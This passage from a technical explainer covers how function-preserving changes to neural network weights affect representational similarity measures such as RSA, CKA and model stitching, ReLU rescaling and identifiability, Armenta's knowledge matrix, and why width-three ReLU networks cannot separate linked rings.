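| Minimum representation norm | ‖W_1 X‖² + ‖W_2‖² | yes |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖² | yes |

The least-squares condition makes the network's output independent of unobserved directions. This fixes the output for every input but adds no constraint on the hidden vectors of the training inputs. The two minimum-norm conditions determine those hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific if the training data alone determine its RSM, and task-agnostic if the RSM also depends on which solution the network has.

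Minimizing the representation norm fixes the RSM as the matrix square root of the outputs' similarity matrix, so it depends on the inputs only through the outputs. Minimizing the weight norm instead fixes an RSM that combines output similarity with input similarity. The two RSMs match when the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

They also agree in the example. One minimum-norm solution has a first matrix with rows (0.84, 0.84) and (0, 0), and a second matrix [1.19 0]. Its squared weights sum to about 2.83, compared with 4 for each of the two earlier networks. It maps both training inputs to the hidden vector (0.84, 0), because the layer discards x1 - x2. A linear probe could recover x1 from either of the earlier hidden layers but not from this one, although all three networks compute x1 + x2.

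### The elephant

To show how much freedom the general and least-squares solutions have, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items in a hierarchy. A pea, for instance, is a vegetable, a plant and a living thing. Each input is a random vector of 16 numbers, and each target is a list of 31 zeros and ones marking the item's place in the hierarchy. The hidden layer has 16 units, so its activation table for the 16 items is a 16-by-16 grid. They found weights that solve the task and make this grid a picture of an elephant.

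Sixteen random vectors of 16 numbers are almost certainly linearly independent, so the input matrix X has an inverse. Let E be the desired grid and Y the matrix of targets. If E also has an inverse, the weights W_1 = EX^(-1) and W_2 = YE^(-1) produce the hidden values E and the outputs Y. A grid with two identical columns has no inverse, because it gives two items the same hidden vector. Braun and colleagues started from weights that approximately produced the elephant and used gradient descent to reach an exact solution.

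The elephant's RSM has a clear structure that is unrelated to the hierarchy. In the minimum-norm solutions, the grids look like noise. With minimum representation norm, however, the RSM shows the hierarchy, because items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar hidden vectors. With minimum weight norm, the RSM mixes the hierarchy with similarities between the random input vectors. Looking at single units would therefore give the wrong impression of both kinds of network.

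### Decoders and similarity scores

Braun and colleagues next tested common analysis methods on hidden layers that change while the function stays the same. They used a random regression task with six inputs, 16 hidden units, two outputs and four training examples. In each run, they moved the weights at random for 100 steps within one family of solutions.

A linear decoder fitted to the hidden vectors at the first step soon failed. It failed even in the minimum-norm families, where the hidden vectors only rotate or reflect, because a decoder's weights depend on the coordinates it was fitted in. A decoder refitted at each step would have worked, since W_2 is a linear decoder and the network's outputs never changed. So when a probe trained on one network fails on another, the second network may still contain the information in different coordinates. Neuroscientists face the same problem with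 representational drift, in which the brain's response to a stimulus changes over time while behaviour stays stable.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the off-diagonal entries of two RSMs, which in these simulations held distances between hidden vectors instead of inner products. The correlation fluctuated unpredictably when either network was task-agnostic, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. It stayed constant when both were task-specific, but a network with minimum representation norm and one with minimum weight norm did not correlate perfectly even when they computed the same function.

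Another common method is to fit a linear regression from one network's hidden vectors to another's and measure the share of variance it explains. This score depended more on the family of solutions than on the function the networks computed. Task-agnostic layers predicted other layers well because they also carry the irrelevant input directions, while task-specific layers predicted task-agnostic ones poorly. The small number of examples probably exaggerates how well task-agnostic layers predict others, because a linear regression from four linearly independent hidden vectors can fit any four target vectors perfectly.

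### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Although a linear network's hidden layer can take almost any shape, trained networks and brains often have representations that reflect the task. Better generalisation does not explain this in the linear case, because the network's output on a new input depends only on the product W_2 W_1, and Q cancels in that product. Braun and colleagues derive the solutions with the lowest error on any second dataset and find that these still allow task-agnostic hidden layers.

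Robustness to input noise fails as an explanation for the same reason. If each input coordinate receives independent noise with variance σ², the expected loss rises by

(σ²/2) ‖W_2 W_1‖².

The least-squares solutions minimise this quantity, and all of them do so equally well, including those with an elephant in the hidden layer.

Noise in the weights is different because it enters between the two matrices. Add random matrices N_1 and N_2 to the weights, and the output becomes

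(W_2 + N_2)(W_1 + N_1) x = W_2 W_1 x + W_2 N_1 x + N_2 W_1 x + N_2 N_1 x.

The second term grows with the weights in W_2, and the third grows with the hidden values W_1 x. The last does not depend on the weights. If the noise variances are suitably scaled, noise raises the expected loss by a constant plus an amount proportional to ‖W_1 X‖² + ‖W_2‖². Minimum-representation-norm solutions are the ones that minimize this sum, so only they are as robust as possible, and they all have the same RSM.

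In the first example network, ‖W_1 X‖² and ‖W_2‖² are both 2. Multiplying the hidden values by 10 and dividing W_2 by 10 preserves the function but changes ‖W_1 X‖² to 200 and ‖W_2‖² to 0.02. Any error in an output weight is then multiplied by a hidden value ten times as large.

### The same tests in ReLU networks

A ReLU network allows fewer function-preserving changes, because most choices of Q do not commute with the nonlinearity. Braun and colleagues tested how much freedom remains in a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units that classifies handwritten digits. Trained from small weights, the network developed a task-specific RSM. They then used optimisation to reshape its activation table for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted label of every training image to stay the same. This is a weaker condition than in the linear case, because the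 output scores can change as long as the highest one stays highest.

For a stricter test, they trained such networks from eight random starts and applied four changes that preserve the outputs exactly, at least on the training images:

- rescaling hidden units and compensating in the next layer
- adding units with random incoming weights and no outgoing weight
- duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights
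- adding first-layer weights along unobserved input directions

The results match the linear theory. Input noise harmed only the networks with extra weights along unobserved directions. Weight noise did not affect those networks, but it made test error rise faster in networks with any of the other three changes than in the original networks. Duplication did the least damage because the noise in the copies partly averages out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised test error. Adding or duplicating units also increases the number of noisy weights, so these comparisons combine the effect of a different representation with that of a larger network.

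Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, work out the theory for nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. They start from the fact that an RSM is a sum with one term per hidden unit:

H^T H = v_1 v_1^T + v_2 v_2^T + ...,

where v_j lists unit j's values on all the inputs. They prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes can only add such terms, duplicate them, rescale them, or undo one of these steps.

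In the XOR network from the first section, for example, the hidden vector for (1, 1) has an inner product of 2 with those for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding a third hidden unit, ReLU(10 × x1), with an outgoing weight of zero leaves the outputs unchanged. But it raises the inner product for (1, 1) and (1, 0) to 102, while the one for (1, 1) and (0, 1) is still 2. The RSM now mainly reflects x1, through a unit that has no effect on the output.

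A wider network has room for more such units. Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible correlations with any reference RSM grows with width up to a limit that does not depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input coordinates, as is common with images, the correlation can typically get arbitrarily close to 1 or -1. For P inputs, P(P-1)/2 - 1 more units than the smallest equivalent network has are enough, which is 4,949 more for 100 images. Minimising the sum of squared weights again gives a unique RSM, under conditions that their two-unit XOR networks satisfy. Unused features then disappear, and the remaining ones count in proportion to their contribution to the output. The proofs do not establish whether other function-preserving changes exist, and they do not cover changes that involve several layers.

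### What training selects

Braun and colleagues use the elephants to show which solutions exist, and do not claim that ordinary training finds them. Several features of training favour other solutions. Weight decay, for example, penalises the sum of squared weights, so it pushes a network towards minimum weight norm.

Small starting weights have a similar effect. In a linear network, gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise or weight decay never changes the matrix W_2^T W_2 - W_1 W_1^T, a known result that Ziyin and Chuang (2025) use in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*. The matrix therefore stays close to zero if the starting weights are small, and it is exactly zero in every solution with minimum weight norm. With large starting weights, the difference between the two products persists, and the final hidden layer depends on where training began.

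Training in practice is also noisy, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each step from a few examples. Ziyin and Chuang model this noise as an extra penalty on the average squared gradient. They study deep linear networks placed between fixed invertible matrices that represent the rest of a larger model. Almost all the solutions with the lowest error have different RSMs, but those that also minimise the penalty share one RSM up to a constant factor. This holds for any two layers of any two such networks, even if the networks differ in depth and width and receive differently transformed inputs. In an experiment in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), two deep linear networks trained separately on randomly transformed handwritten digits became aligned in every pair of layers, which is consistent with the theorem.

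These pressures do not all favour the same hidden layer. Ziyin and Chuang show that under weight decay the hidden layers depend on how the inputs were transformed, so the match is no longer perfect. Their proof also requires prediction errors that are independent of the input. They note that large trained models reach only about 0.2 on a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match.

There is less theory for nonlinear networks. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) analyses very wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with noisy SGD and weight decay. As the noise tends to zero, the network behaves like one with a limited number of units, and that number depends on the geometry of the training data. This should remove many of the spare units that make an RSM easy to manipulate. But Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starts and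 found two groups of solutions whose RSMs are nearly uncorrelated. The groups give the same outputs on the four binary inputs but compute different functions elsewhere.

The hidden layers of trained networks are therefore probably much less arbitrary than the elephant. But matching RSMs may come from a shared training method as well as a shared function, and mismatched RSMs are weak evidence that two networks compute different things.

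### A definition under which similar representations guarantee similar function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026) prove in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that similar representations guarantee similar function, and that the reverse does not hold. Braun and colleagues find no guarantee in either direction, but the two papers define both kinds of similarity differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

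Usable information is what a chosen family of predictors, such as all linear ones, can extract from a representation. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task's answer to what the other provides. Representational similarity is the same condition with the input in place of the answer. Two representations that meet it are also functionally similar for any task whose answer is computed from the input, as long as chaining two predictors in the family gives another predictor in the family.

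Braun and colleagues treat a network's function as its actual output, including the effect of W_2, so the networks with W_2 = [1 1] and W_2 = [1 -1] have different functions even though they have the same hidden layer. Under the usable-information definition, their hidden layers are functionally similar for every task, because a new readout could compute either network's output from either layer.

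Whether the hidden vectors h and Qh count as the same also depends on the definition of representational similarity. Their RSMs can be very different, but a linear map converts each into the other, so they count as the same if the family of allowed maps contains all linear maps. If it contains only rotations and reflections, they generally do not. Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, but the minimum-norm network from the example shows why the reverse does not hold. Its hidden layer supports the task x1 + x2 as well as the original layer does, so the two are functionally similar for that task. But it does not encode x1 - x2, so no predictor can reconstruct the original layer from it.

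Almudévar and Ortega checked the theory on 58 image classifiers and 12,459 pairs of layers. They measured representational similarity by how well a fitted map reconstructs one layer from the other, using the worse of the two directions. To measure functional similarity, they fed one layer through a fitted map into the rest of the other network and divided the resulting accuracy by that network's normal accuracy. As representational similarity approached 1, the probability that this ratio exceeded 0.95 also approached 1. Many pairs with low representational similarity also had ratios above 0.95.

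They also found that RSA scores closely follow the reconstruction score when the fitted map can only rotate, reflect and uniformly rescale (R² = 0.912, in fully connected networks). A low RSA score can therefore simply mean that these operations aren't enough to convert one layer into the other. The experiments cover supervised image classifiers, include no transformers, and never compare a convolutional network with a fully connected one.

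## Image classifiers whose hidden units are rescaled

In a linear network, any invertible matrix Q can transform the hidden layer, because the next layer can undo it. With a ReLU between the two layers, this works only if applying Q before the ReLU gives the same result as applying it afterwards:

ReLU(Qz) = Q ReLU(z) for every z.

Most matrices fail this test. The Q from the previous section's example, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), fails for the pre-activations z = (1, -1). Applying Q first gives (0, -1), which the ReLU turns into (0, 0). Applying the ReLU first gives (1, 0), which Q leaves unchanged. The only invertible matrices that pass reorder the units, multiply each unit by a positive number, or do both. Multiplying by a negative number fails because a ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

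In the XOR network from the first section, multiplying the weights into h1 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives

h1 = ReLU(10x1 + 10x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)

y = 0.1h1 - 2h2

| Input | Hidden vector before | Hidden vector after | Output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (20, 1) | 0 |

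h1's share of the layer's total variance over the four inputs rises from 73% to 99.6%. A plot of the direction with the most variance would now show almost only h1, although the network's output depends on h2 just as much as before.

Other methods give the same answer for both networks. Ranking inputs by how large they make h1 gives the same order, and setting h1 to zero has the same effect on the output. A linear probe also makes the same predictions, because it can divide its weight on h1 by 10. The predictions change if the probe's training penalises large weights, because a unit with larger values needs a smaller weight and so incurs a smaller penalty.

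The rescaling works because a ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. It does not work for tanh, an S-shaped curve from -1 to 1, because doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output only from 0.76 to 0.96. However, tanh(-z) = -tanh(z), so the next layer can compensate for a change of sign. The values of a tanh unit therefore have a fixed scale but an arbitrary sign, and the reverse is true of a ReLU unit.

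### Other weights for the same function

Reordering and rescaling hidden units always preserve a ReLU network's function. Whether other changes to the weights also preserve it depends on how much about the weights can be inferred from the function. Each hidden unit can create a crease in the function, where the unit's pre-activation passes through zero and the slope of the output changes.

The XOR network has two creases, along x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1. Any other network with two hidden ReLU units that computes the same function on the whole plane needs one unit for each crease. The position of a crease determines the unit's incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. Once that factor is known, the change in slope at the crease determines the outgoing weight.

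We still need to determine on which side of its crease each unit is active. Since ReLU(-u) = ReLU(u) - u, switching sides adds a linear term to the output. Switching h1 adds -(x1 + x2), switching h2 adds 2(x1 + x2 - 1), and switching both adds x1 + x2 - 2. The output bias can cancel only a constant, so none of these switches preserves the function. All two-unit solutions are therefore reordered and rescaled copies of the same network.

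In other networks the linear terms cancel. For example,

ReLU(x) - ReLU(x - 1) = 1 + ReLU(-x) - ReLU(1 - x)

for every x. Both sides describe a ramp that rises from 0 to 1, and both use two hidden units. At x = 2, however, the hidden vector is (2, 1) in the first network and (0, 0) in the second, so no reordering or rescaling connects them.

In deeper networks, first-layer creases are straight, while a later unit's crease usually bends where it crosses one from an earlier layer. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, use these bends to infer the order of the layers. They prove that every fully connected ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers are all at least two units wide has an open set of weights that the network's function determines up to reordering and positive rescaling of the hidden units. "Open" means that sufficiently small changes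 to the weights stay within the set. Earlier results needed stronger conditions, such as layers that never get wider or hidden layers at least as wide as the input.

The theorem also gives the maximum number of independent ways that small weight changes can alter the function. This maximum is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one scale that can change without altering the function. The XOR architecture has nine weights and biases and two hidden units, so its maximum is seven.

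"Most" in the paper's title refers to architectures rather than weights. The theorem does not give the size of the open set or show whether training reaches it. Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of networks from which no unit can be removed, but whose weights can still vary continuously in ways other than rescaling without changing the function. Wide networks with inactive or duplicate units have further freedom, which Braun and colleagues used in their experiments. Every ReLU network allows its hidden units to be reordered and rescaled without changing the function, and some networks allow no other such changes.

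### Three classifiers and their rescaled copies

In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) measured how much rescaling affects standard similarity measures in three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. Armenta made 50 copies of each network, multiplying hidden units by random factors between 0 and 2 and compensating in the following layers. Armenta then compared the last hidden layer of each copy with that of the original on the same 25,000 images. This layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152 and 1,024 in the other two.

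These networks contain batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales hidden values during training. After training, it is an affine map with fixed constants, so the rescaled copies can compensate for it exactly, but their hidden vectors still change. If the scaling factors are spread evenly between 0 and 2, their average squared distance from 1 is 1/3, so a hidden vector typically moves by about 58% of its length.

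Three of the measures in the experiment give the following average scores:

| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA (perfect match: 1) | 0.908 | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| RSA (perfect match: 1) | 0.841 | 0.908 | 0.958 |
| Procrustes distance (perfect match: 0) | 777 | 1,471 | 632 |
| Procrustes distance as a share of its maximum | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each unit's average from its column of the activation table. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' representational similarity matrices (RSMs), with each matrix treated as one long vector. Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations changes neither the RSM nor the score. Rescaling the whole layer doesn't change the score either, because it multiplies every RSM entry by the same factor. Multiplying each unit by a different number changes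 the entries unevenly, which lowers the score.

How much it falls depends on the unit. On the four XOR inputs, CKA between the original network and the copy with h1 multiplied by 10 is 0.98. Multiplying h2 by 10 instead lowers it to 0.82, because h1 already had most of the variance and h2 did not. (Armenta used a version of CKA that corrects for a small upward bias, which this calculation leaves out.)

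Procrustes distance also subtracts the averages, then rotates or reflects one table to bring it as close as possible to the other and measures the remaining distance. Rotating or reflecting a table therefore doesn't change the result, but changing its overall size does. The distance also grows with the number of images, so a value of 777 is hard to interpret without knowing the maximum.

None of the six distinct hidden-layer measures that returned a value gave a perfect match. Armenta points out that this follows from their definitions, since none is invariant to multiplying each unit by its own factor. The experiment is useful because it shows the size of the effect, which would shrink with factors closer to 1 and grow with a wider range.

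The CKA scores still clearly separate these pairs from networks that compute different functions. Two networks with different architectures score between 0.36 and 0.54, and a trained network scores at most 0.06 against an untrained one of the same architecture. A CKA of 0.9 is good evidence that two networks are closely related, but its falling short of 1 is not evidence that they compute different functions.

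### Measures that remove the scale

Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of units in each of two networks such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is typically the average correlation. If a unit's output is 10 times larger in a copy of the network, the analysis can divide that unit's weight by 10. It can undo multiplication by any invertible matrix in the same way, so all the correlations between a network and its rescaled copy are exactly 1. Armenta confirmed this on synthetic data but did not include the method in the main experiment.

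This invariance is a drawback because canonical correlation ignores far more changes than a ReLU network allows. The method would score the elephant as a perfect match for a layer whose geometry matches the task, if an invertible matrix connects them. A direction with almost no variance, which may be mostly noise, counts as much as the direction with the most variance. And if the hidden vectors in each layer are linearly independent, any two layers match perfectly, for the same reason that linear regression gave a perfect match in the previous section.

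Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA as a way to compare networks in a 2019 paper. They set canonical correlation aside because its score stays the same under every invertible linear map. A common variant, SVCCA, first discards the directions with the least variance, which reduces the influence of noise. But rescaling affects which directions it keeps, and Armenta found scores of 0.97 to 0.99 instead of 1.

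One can also remove only the changes that every ReLU network allows. Dividing each unit's column by its standard deviation removes any positive factor, and matching the units one to one removes their order. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) proposes a related method that scales each unit's incoming weights to a standard length and describes the unit by the set of inputs on which it is active. Multiplying a unit by a positive factor never changes this set. In the XOR network, h1 is active on three of the binary inputs and h2 on one of those three, so their overlap is 1/3 at any scale. However, the sets do not show how active a unit is. ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 + 3x2) are active on the same three inputs, so the method could not tell them apart from these inputs.

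Model stitching, which Almudévar and Ortega used to measure functional similarity, instead tests whether one network's later layers can use another's hidden layer through a trained affine map. That map can undo any rescaling. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) explains that two networks can pass this test even if they rely on different features of an image.

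They solve this by training the affine map on artificial images. They start each image as random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. The second network may respond to the two images quite differently, in which case the trained map works less well on real photographs. Under this stricter test, ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial images (images altered to cause errors) looked less alike than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

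### The knowledge matrix

Armenta proposes replacing the hidden vector with a description of what the whole network does near an input. Inside a linear region, a ReLU network computes an affine map y = Jx + c. The knowledge matrix arranges J and c as

M(x) = [J diag(x) | c].

Here diag(x) multiplies each column of J by the matching input coordinate, and c is the last column. The matrix has one row per output, and the entries in each row sum to that output because y = Jx + c.

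Near (1, 1), the XOR network computes y = 2 - x1 - x2. This gives J = [-1 -1] and c = 2, so the knowledge matrix is [-1, -1 | 2], whose entries sum to the output, 0.

The scale of the hidden units cancels along every path through the network. The input x1 reaches the output through h1 with a weight of 1 × 1 = 1 and through h2 with a weight of 1 × (-2) = -2, for a total of -1. The bias of h2 contributes (-1) × (-2) = 2 to the output. After the rescaling, the path through h1 has weights 10 and 0.1, whose product is still 1. Reordering the units only changes the order in which the paths are added.

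Armenta proves the stronger result that, for an input x inside a linear region, the matrix depends only on the function near x. Two networks that agree near x therefore have the same matrix, even if their architectures differ. If no input coordinate is zero, the matrix also determines the function near x, since dividing the columns by the coordinates recovers J. If a coordinate is zero, its column is zero too, so the matrix does not determine the slope in that direction.

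As in the linear networks of the previous section, the hidden vector has neither property. In the XOR network, changing the output weights from (1, -2) to (1.5, -3) leaves every hidden vector unchanged, and the output at (1, 1) is still 0. But near that input the output now falls 1.5 times as fast, and the knowledge matrix becomes [-1.5, -1.5 | 3].

For ReLU networks, the matrix rearranges known quantities. All columns but the last equal "gradient times input", a standard method for explaining a prediction that multiplies the output's slope along each input coordinate by that coordinate's value. The last column is the total contribution of the biases. Armenta states this equivalence as a theorem and credits earlier work with the decomposition.

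The equivalence holds for continuous activation functions made of two straight pieces that meet at the origin, such as ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small slope for negative numbers) and the absolute value. For other functions, Armenta defines the matrix using the ratio of a unit's output to its pre-activation instead of the slope. With tanh, each row still adds up to the corresponding output, but the matrix no longer depends only on the function near x. For a single tanh unit at x = 1, the matrix is [0.76 | 0]. A network that computes the tangent line at that point has the same value and slope there, but its matrix is [0.42 | 0.34].

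Even with ReLU, two networks that compute the same function can have different matrices at an input on a region boundary, and three of the four binary XOR inputs lie on such boundaries. For example, the network ReLU(x - 1) - ReLU(1 - x) + 1 outputs x for every input x, but its matrix at x = 1 is [0 | 1], while a network that passes x through unchanged has [1 | 0].

Rescaling the hidden units does not change the matrix, but moving the zero of the input scale does, and that zero is also arbitrary. If we add 1 to both XOR inputs and adjust the first-layer biases to compensate, the input (1, 1) becomes (2, 2) and its matrix becomes [-2, -2 | 4], although the network's outputs stay the same. Image classifiers usually subtract an average colour from each pixel, and this choice affects the matrix in the same way.

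The knowledge matrix's shape depends only on the number of inputs and outputs, so it can be used to compare different architectures directly on a single image. For the three ImageNet networks, it has 1,000 rows and 150,529 columns, or about 150 million numbers per image. The average distance between matrices is smallest for ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet (0.0107) and largest for DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet (0.0180). CKA, a similarity measure, ranks these two pairs in the opposite order, with 0.358 for the first and 0.539 for the second.

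Armenta does not claim that either ranking is right, because no one knows the correct order and the matrix distances also depend on the scale of each network's outputs. The three networks also compute different functions, so the comparison does not test the theorem about different architectures that compute the same function. Armenta calls that test the most important next step.

### Where ordinary hidden vectors work better

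Earlier work had proposed using the knowledge matrix to detect adversarial images. Armenta tested this with AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Armenta trained six standard outlier detectors on clean images, using either the last hidden layer or the knowledge matrix, and then had them score clean images and images from 16 kinds of attack. The table shows the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial image as more unusual than a random clean one, averaged over the attacks, where guessing would give 0.5.

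| Detector | Last hidden layer | Knowledge matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.917 | 0.638 |
| Kernel density | 0.909 | 0.788 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.904 | 0.798 |
| Isolation forest | 0.853 | 0.518 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.847 | 0.374 |
| One-class SVM | 0.512 | 0.550 |

The hidden layer outperforms the knowledge matrix with five of the six detectors, and the sixth barely works with either representation. With the best detector for each attack, the hidden layer does better on all 16 attacks. The size of the knowledge matrix does not fully explain this. When Armenta compressed both representations to 16 dimensions for the Mahalanobis detector, the hidden layer still scored higher, at 0.925 compared with 0.817. Keeping more dimensions lowered the matrix's score further, to 0.590, so apparently much of the extra detail did not help with this task.

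A second test shows that the matrix describes the network only near the image. For 54 combinations of network, image and classes, Armenta used the affine map at the image to calculate the smallest change to the image that should make the network prefer a different class. None of the changes worked. Each was large enough to move the image into another linear region, where a different affine map applies.

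The detection result is consistent with the theory. A detector for one trained network always works with the same network weights, so the scale of the hidden units does not change between the detector's training and its use. Invariance to rescaling therefore offers no advantage, and the hidden layer can be more useful even though its coordinates are partly arbitrary. Invariance matters more when researchers compare two networks, or apply a threshold or distance from one network to another.

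Even then, the random factors in Armenta's experiment may exaggerate the problem, because training does not produce random scales. With weight decay, for example, multiplying the weights into h1 in the original XOR network by k makes the unit's share of the penalty 2k² + 1/k². This is 3 for the original weights, about 200 for k = 10, and smallest at k = 0.84. A plain ReLU network trained with weight decay therefore tends towards a particular scale for each unit, although that scale still depends on what the unit has learned. Armenta studied only fixed, trained networks, and leaves to a second paper the question of whether independently trained networks arrive at the same knowledge matrix.

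## Two linked rings plotted layer by layer

Rescaling or reordering hidden units changes how a plot of a layer looks, but it cannot unlink two linked rings. When a layer has only three units, each hidden vector is a point in three-dimensional space, so a plot can show the rings exactly. Ren and Lim (2026) prove in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* that a ReLU network whose layers are never wider than three cannot make two linked rings linearly separable, however many layers it has. Two rings are linearly separable if some plane has one ring on each side, and the output layer needs such a plane to classify every point correctly.

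The idea that networks classify data by untangling it appeared earlier in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), a blog post in which Chris Olah plotted networks with two or three units per layer and drew each layer as a gradual deformation of space. In one example, the data are a disc and a ring that surrounds it in the plane. Olah proves that a layer of two tanh units with an invertible weight matrix stretches and bends the plane without tearing or folding it, so the ring still surrounds the disc. A matrix without an inverse squashes the plane onto a line or a point, where the disc and ring overlap. With a third unit, the network can easily separate them. The proof does not cover ReLU, which maps many different points to the same one.

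In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) used Betti numbers to track entangled shapes through trained networks. Betti numbers count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows, and they fall as the layers simplify the shapes. But they cannot show whether two rings are linked, because the rings have two pieces and two loops either way.

### The linking number

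Let t and s run from 0 to 2π. Ring X consists of the points (cos t, sin t, 0), which form a horizontal circle around the origin. Ring Y consists of the points (0, 1 + cos s, sin s), which form an upright circle passing through the centre of X.

The linking number counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. To find it, draw both curves on paper with a direction of travel, give each crossing between them a value of +1 or -1 according to the directions of the two strands, and halve the sum. Two linked rings have two crossings with the same sign, so their linking number is 1 or -1. If two separate rings overlap in the drawing, their crossings cancel and the number is 0. An equivalent formula is

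link(X, Y) = (1/4π) ∮∮ (x - y) · (dx × dy) / |x - y|³,

where x runs along one curve and y along the other.

The integral's value, the linking number, is always an integer. As the curves move continuously, it can change only if they touch, because otherwise the integral varies continuously and cannot jump from one integer to another.

If a plane separates two rings, their linking number is 0, because each can shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other. A network that classifies the rings perfectly must therefore change their linking number from ±1 to 0. It must also keep the rings from touching, because later layers cannot separate two points that have the same hidden vector.

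### Why three ReLU units are not enough

Ren and Lim show that no step in the network can do both.

An invertible affine map can change only the sign of the linking number. If its matrix has a positive determinant, a continuous path of invertible matrices connects it to the identity. No two points meet along this path, so the linking number stays the same. A negative determinant adds a reflection, which changes the linking number from 1 to -1.

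An affine map without an inverse makes linked rings touch. Under such a map, moving a point along some direction v does not change its image, so sliding Y along v leaves Y's image unchanged. Suppose the images of the two rings did not touch. Then X and Y could not touch during the slide, since the image of any shared point would lie in both images. The linking number can change only if the rings touch, but it goes from ±1 to 0 once Y has slid far enough for a plane to separate the rings, so the images must touch. In the example, dropping the height turns Y into a line segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2), which crosses the circle X at (0, 1).

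For the ReLU, let each point x move in a straight line to its new position:

(1 - t) x + t ReLU(x), with t going from 0 to 1.

A point on X and a point on Y differ in at least one coordinate. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so if it is applied gradually, the smaller value stays smaller until the end, when the two may become equal, as -2 and -1 do at 0. If all three coordinates become equal for some pair of points, the rings touch and perfect classification is no longer possible. Otherwise the rings never touch, and their linking number stays the same.

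The ReLU argument works for any continuous activation that is monotonic (only rises or only falls), such as tanh or the sigmoid, though a falling one can flip the sign. Ren and Lim also extend the theorem to closed shapes of dimensions m and n in a space of m + n + 1 dimensions, such as a point and a ring in the plane, or two spheres in five-dimensional space.

### Folding the rings apart

The absolute value is not monotonic, so the ReLU argument fails for it. As -2 moves in a straight line to 2, it passes the number 1, which does not move. The two values meet on the way even though they end up different. A ReLU network with skip connections can compute the absolute value in one residual block, since

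|x| = x + 2 ReLU(-x).

For x = -3 this gives -3 + 6 = 3, and for x = 3 it gives 3 + 0 = 3. Ren and Lim use such folds to separate the rings. They first replace y with |y|, then replace y with 1 - y and take the absolute value of all three coordinates.

| Stage | Ring X | Ring Y | Linking number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (cos t, sin t, 0) | (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) | ±1 |
| After folding y | (cos t, \|sin t\|, 0) | (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) | 0 |
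| After folding all three | (\|cos t\|, 1 - \|sin t\|, 0) | (0, \|cos s\|, \|sin s\|) | 0 |

The fold in y turns X into a half circle that doubles back on itself, which brings the linking number to 0. But the half circle still passes through the centre of Y, so no plane separates the two rings. The remaining folds turn both rings into quarter circles. The sum y + z - x is then at most 0 everywhere on X and at least 1 everywhere on Y, so a single affine function classifies them. Two residual blocks can do this, because their biases can include the shift from y to 1 - y.

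GELU and Swish, two activations common in recent networks, dip below zero for some negative inputs before levelling off. An affine map can move the data to the bottom of this dip, where the activation acts as a fold. Ren and Lim construct an attention layer with a similar dip.

An extra unit also removes the obstacle. In the simplest, one-dimensional case, the network must separate the numbers between -1/3 and 1/3 from numbers further out on both sides. A network with one monotonic unit per layer fails because it can only keep or reverse the order of the numbers, or merge some of them. Two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x), separate the groups because they add up to |x|. For the rings, four units per layer are enough. By a known theorem, ReLU networks of width d + 1 can approximate any continuous function on a bounded part of d-dimensional space, including one that is 0 on one ring and 1 on the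 other.

### What training finds

Ren and Lim thickened the rings into tubes, sampled 6,000 points and trained networks of width three from 30 random starts at each depth. The table gives accuracy on held-out points.

| Layers | ReLU, average | ReLU, best | GELU, average | GELU, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.3% | 92.8% | 89.3% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 77.1% | 92.5% | 90.0% | 100% |
| 12 | 57.7% | 91.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
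| 20 | 50.3% | 54.4% | 52.8% | 90.1% |

ReLU networks with skip connections did better. At every depth from 3 to 8, the best run reached 100%, and the averages ranged from 96.6% to 98.5%.

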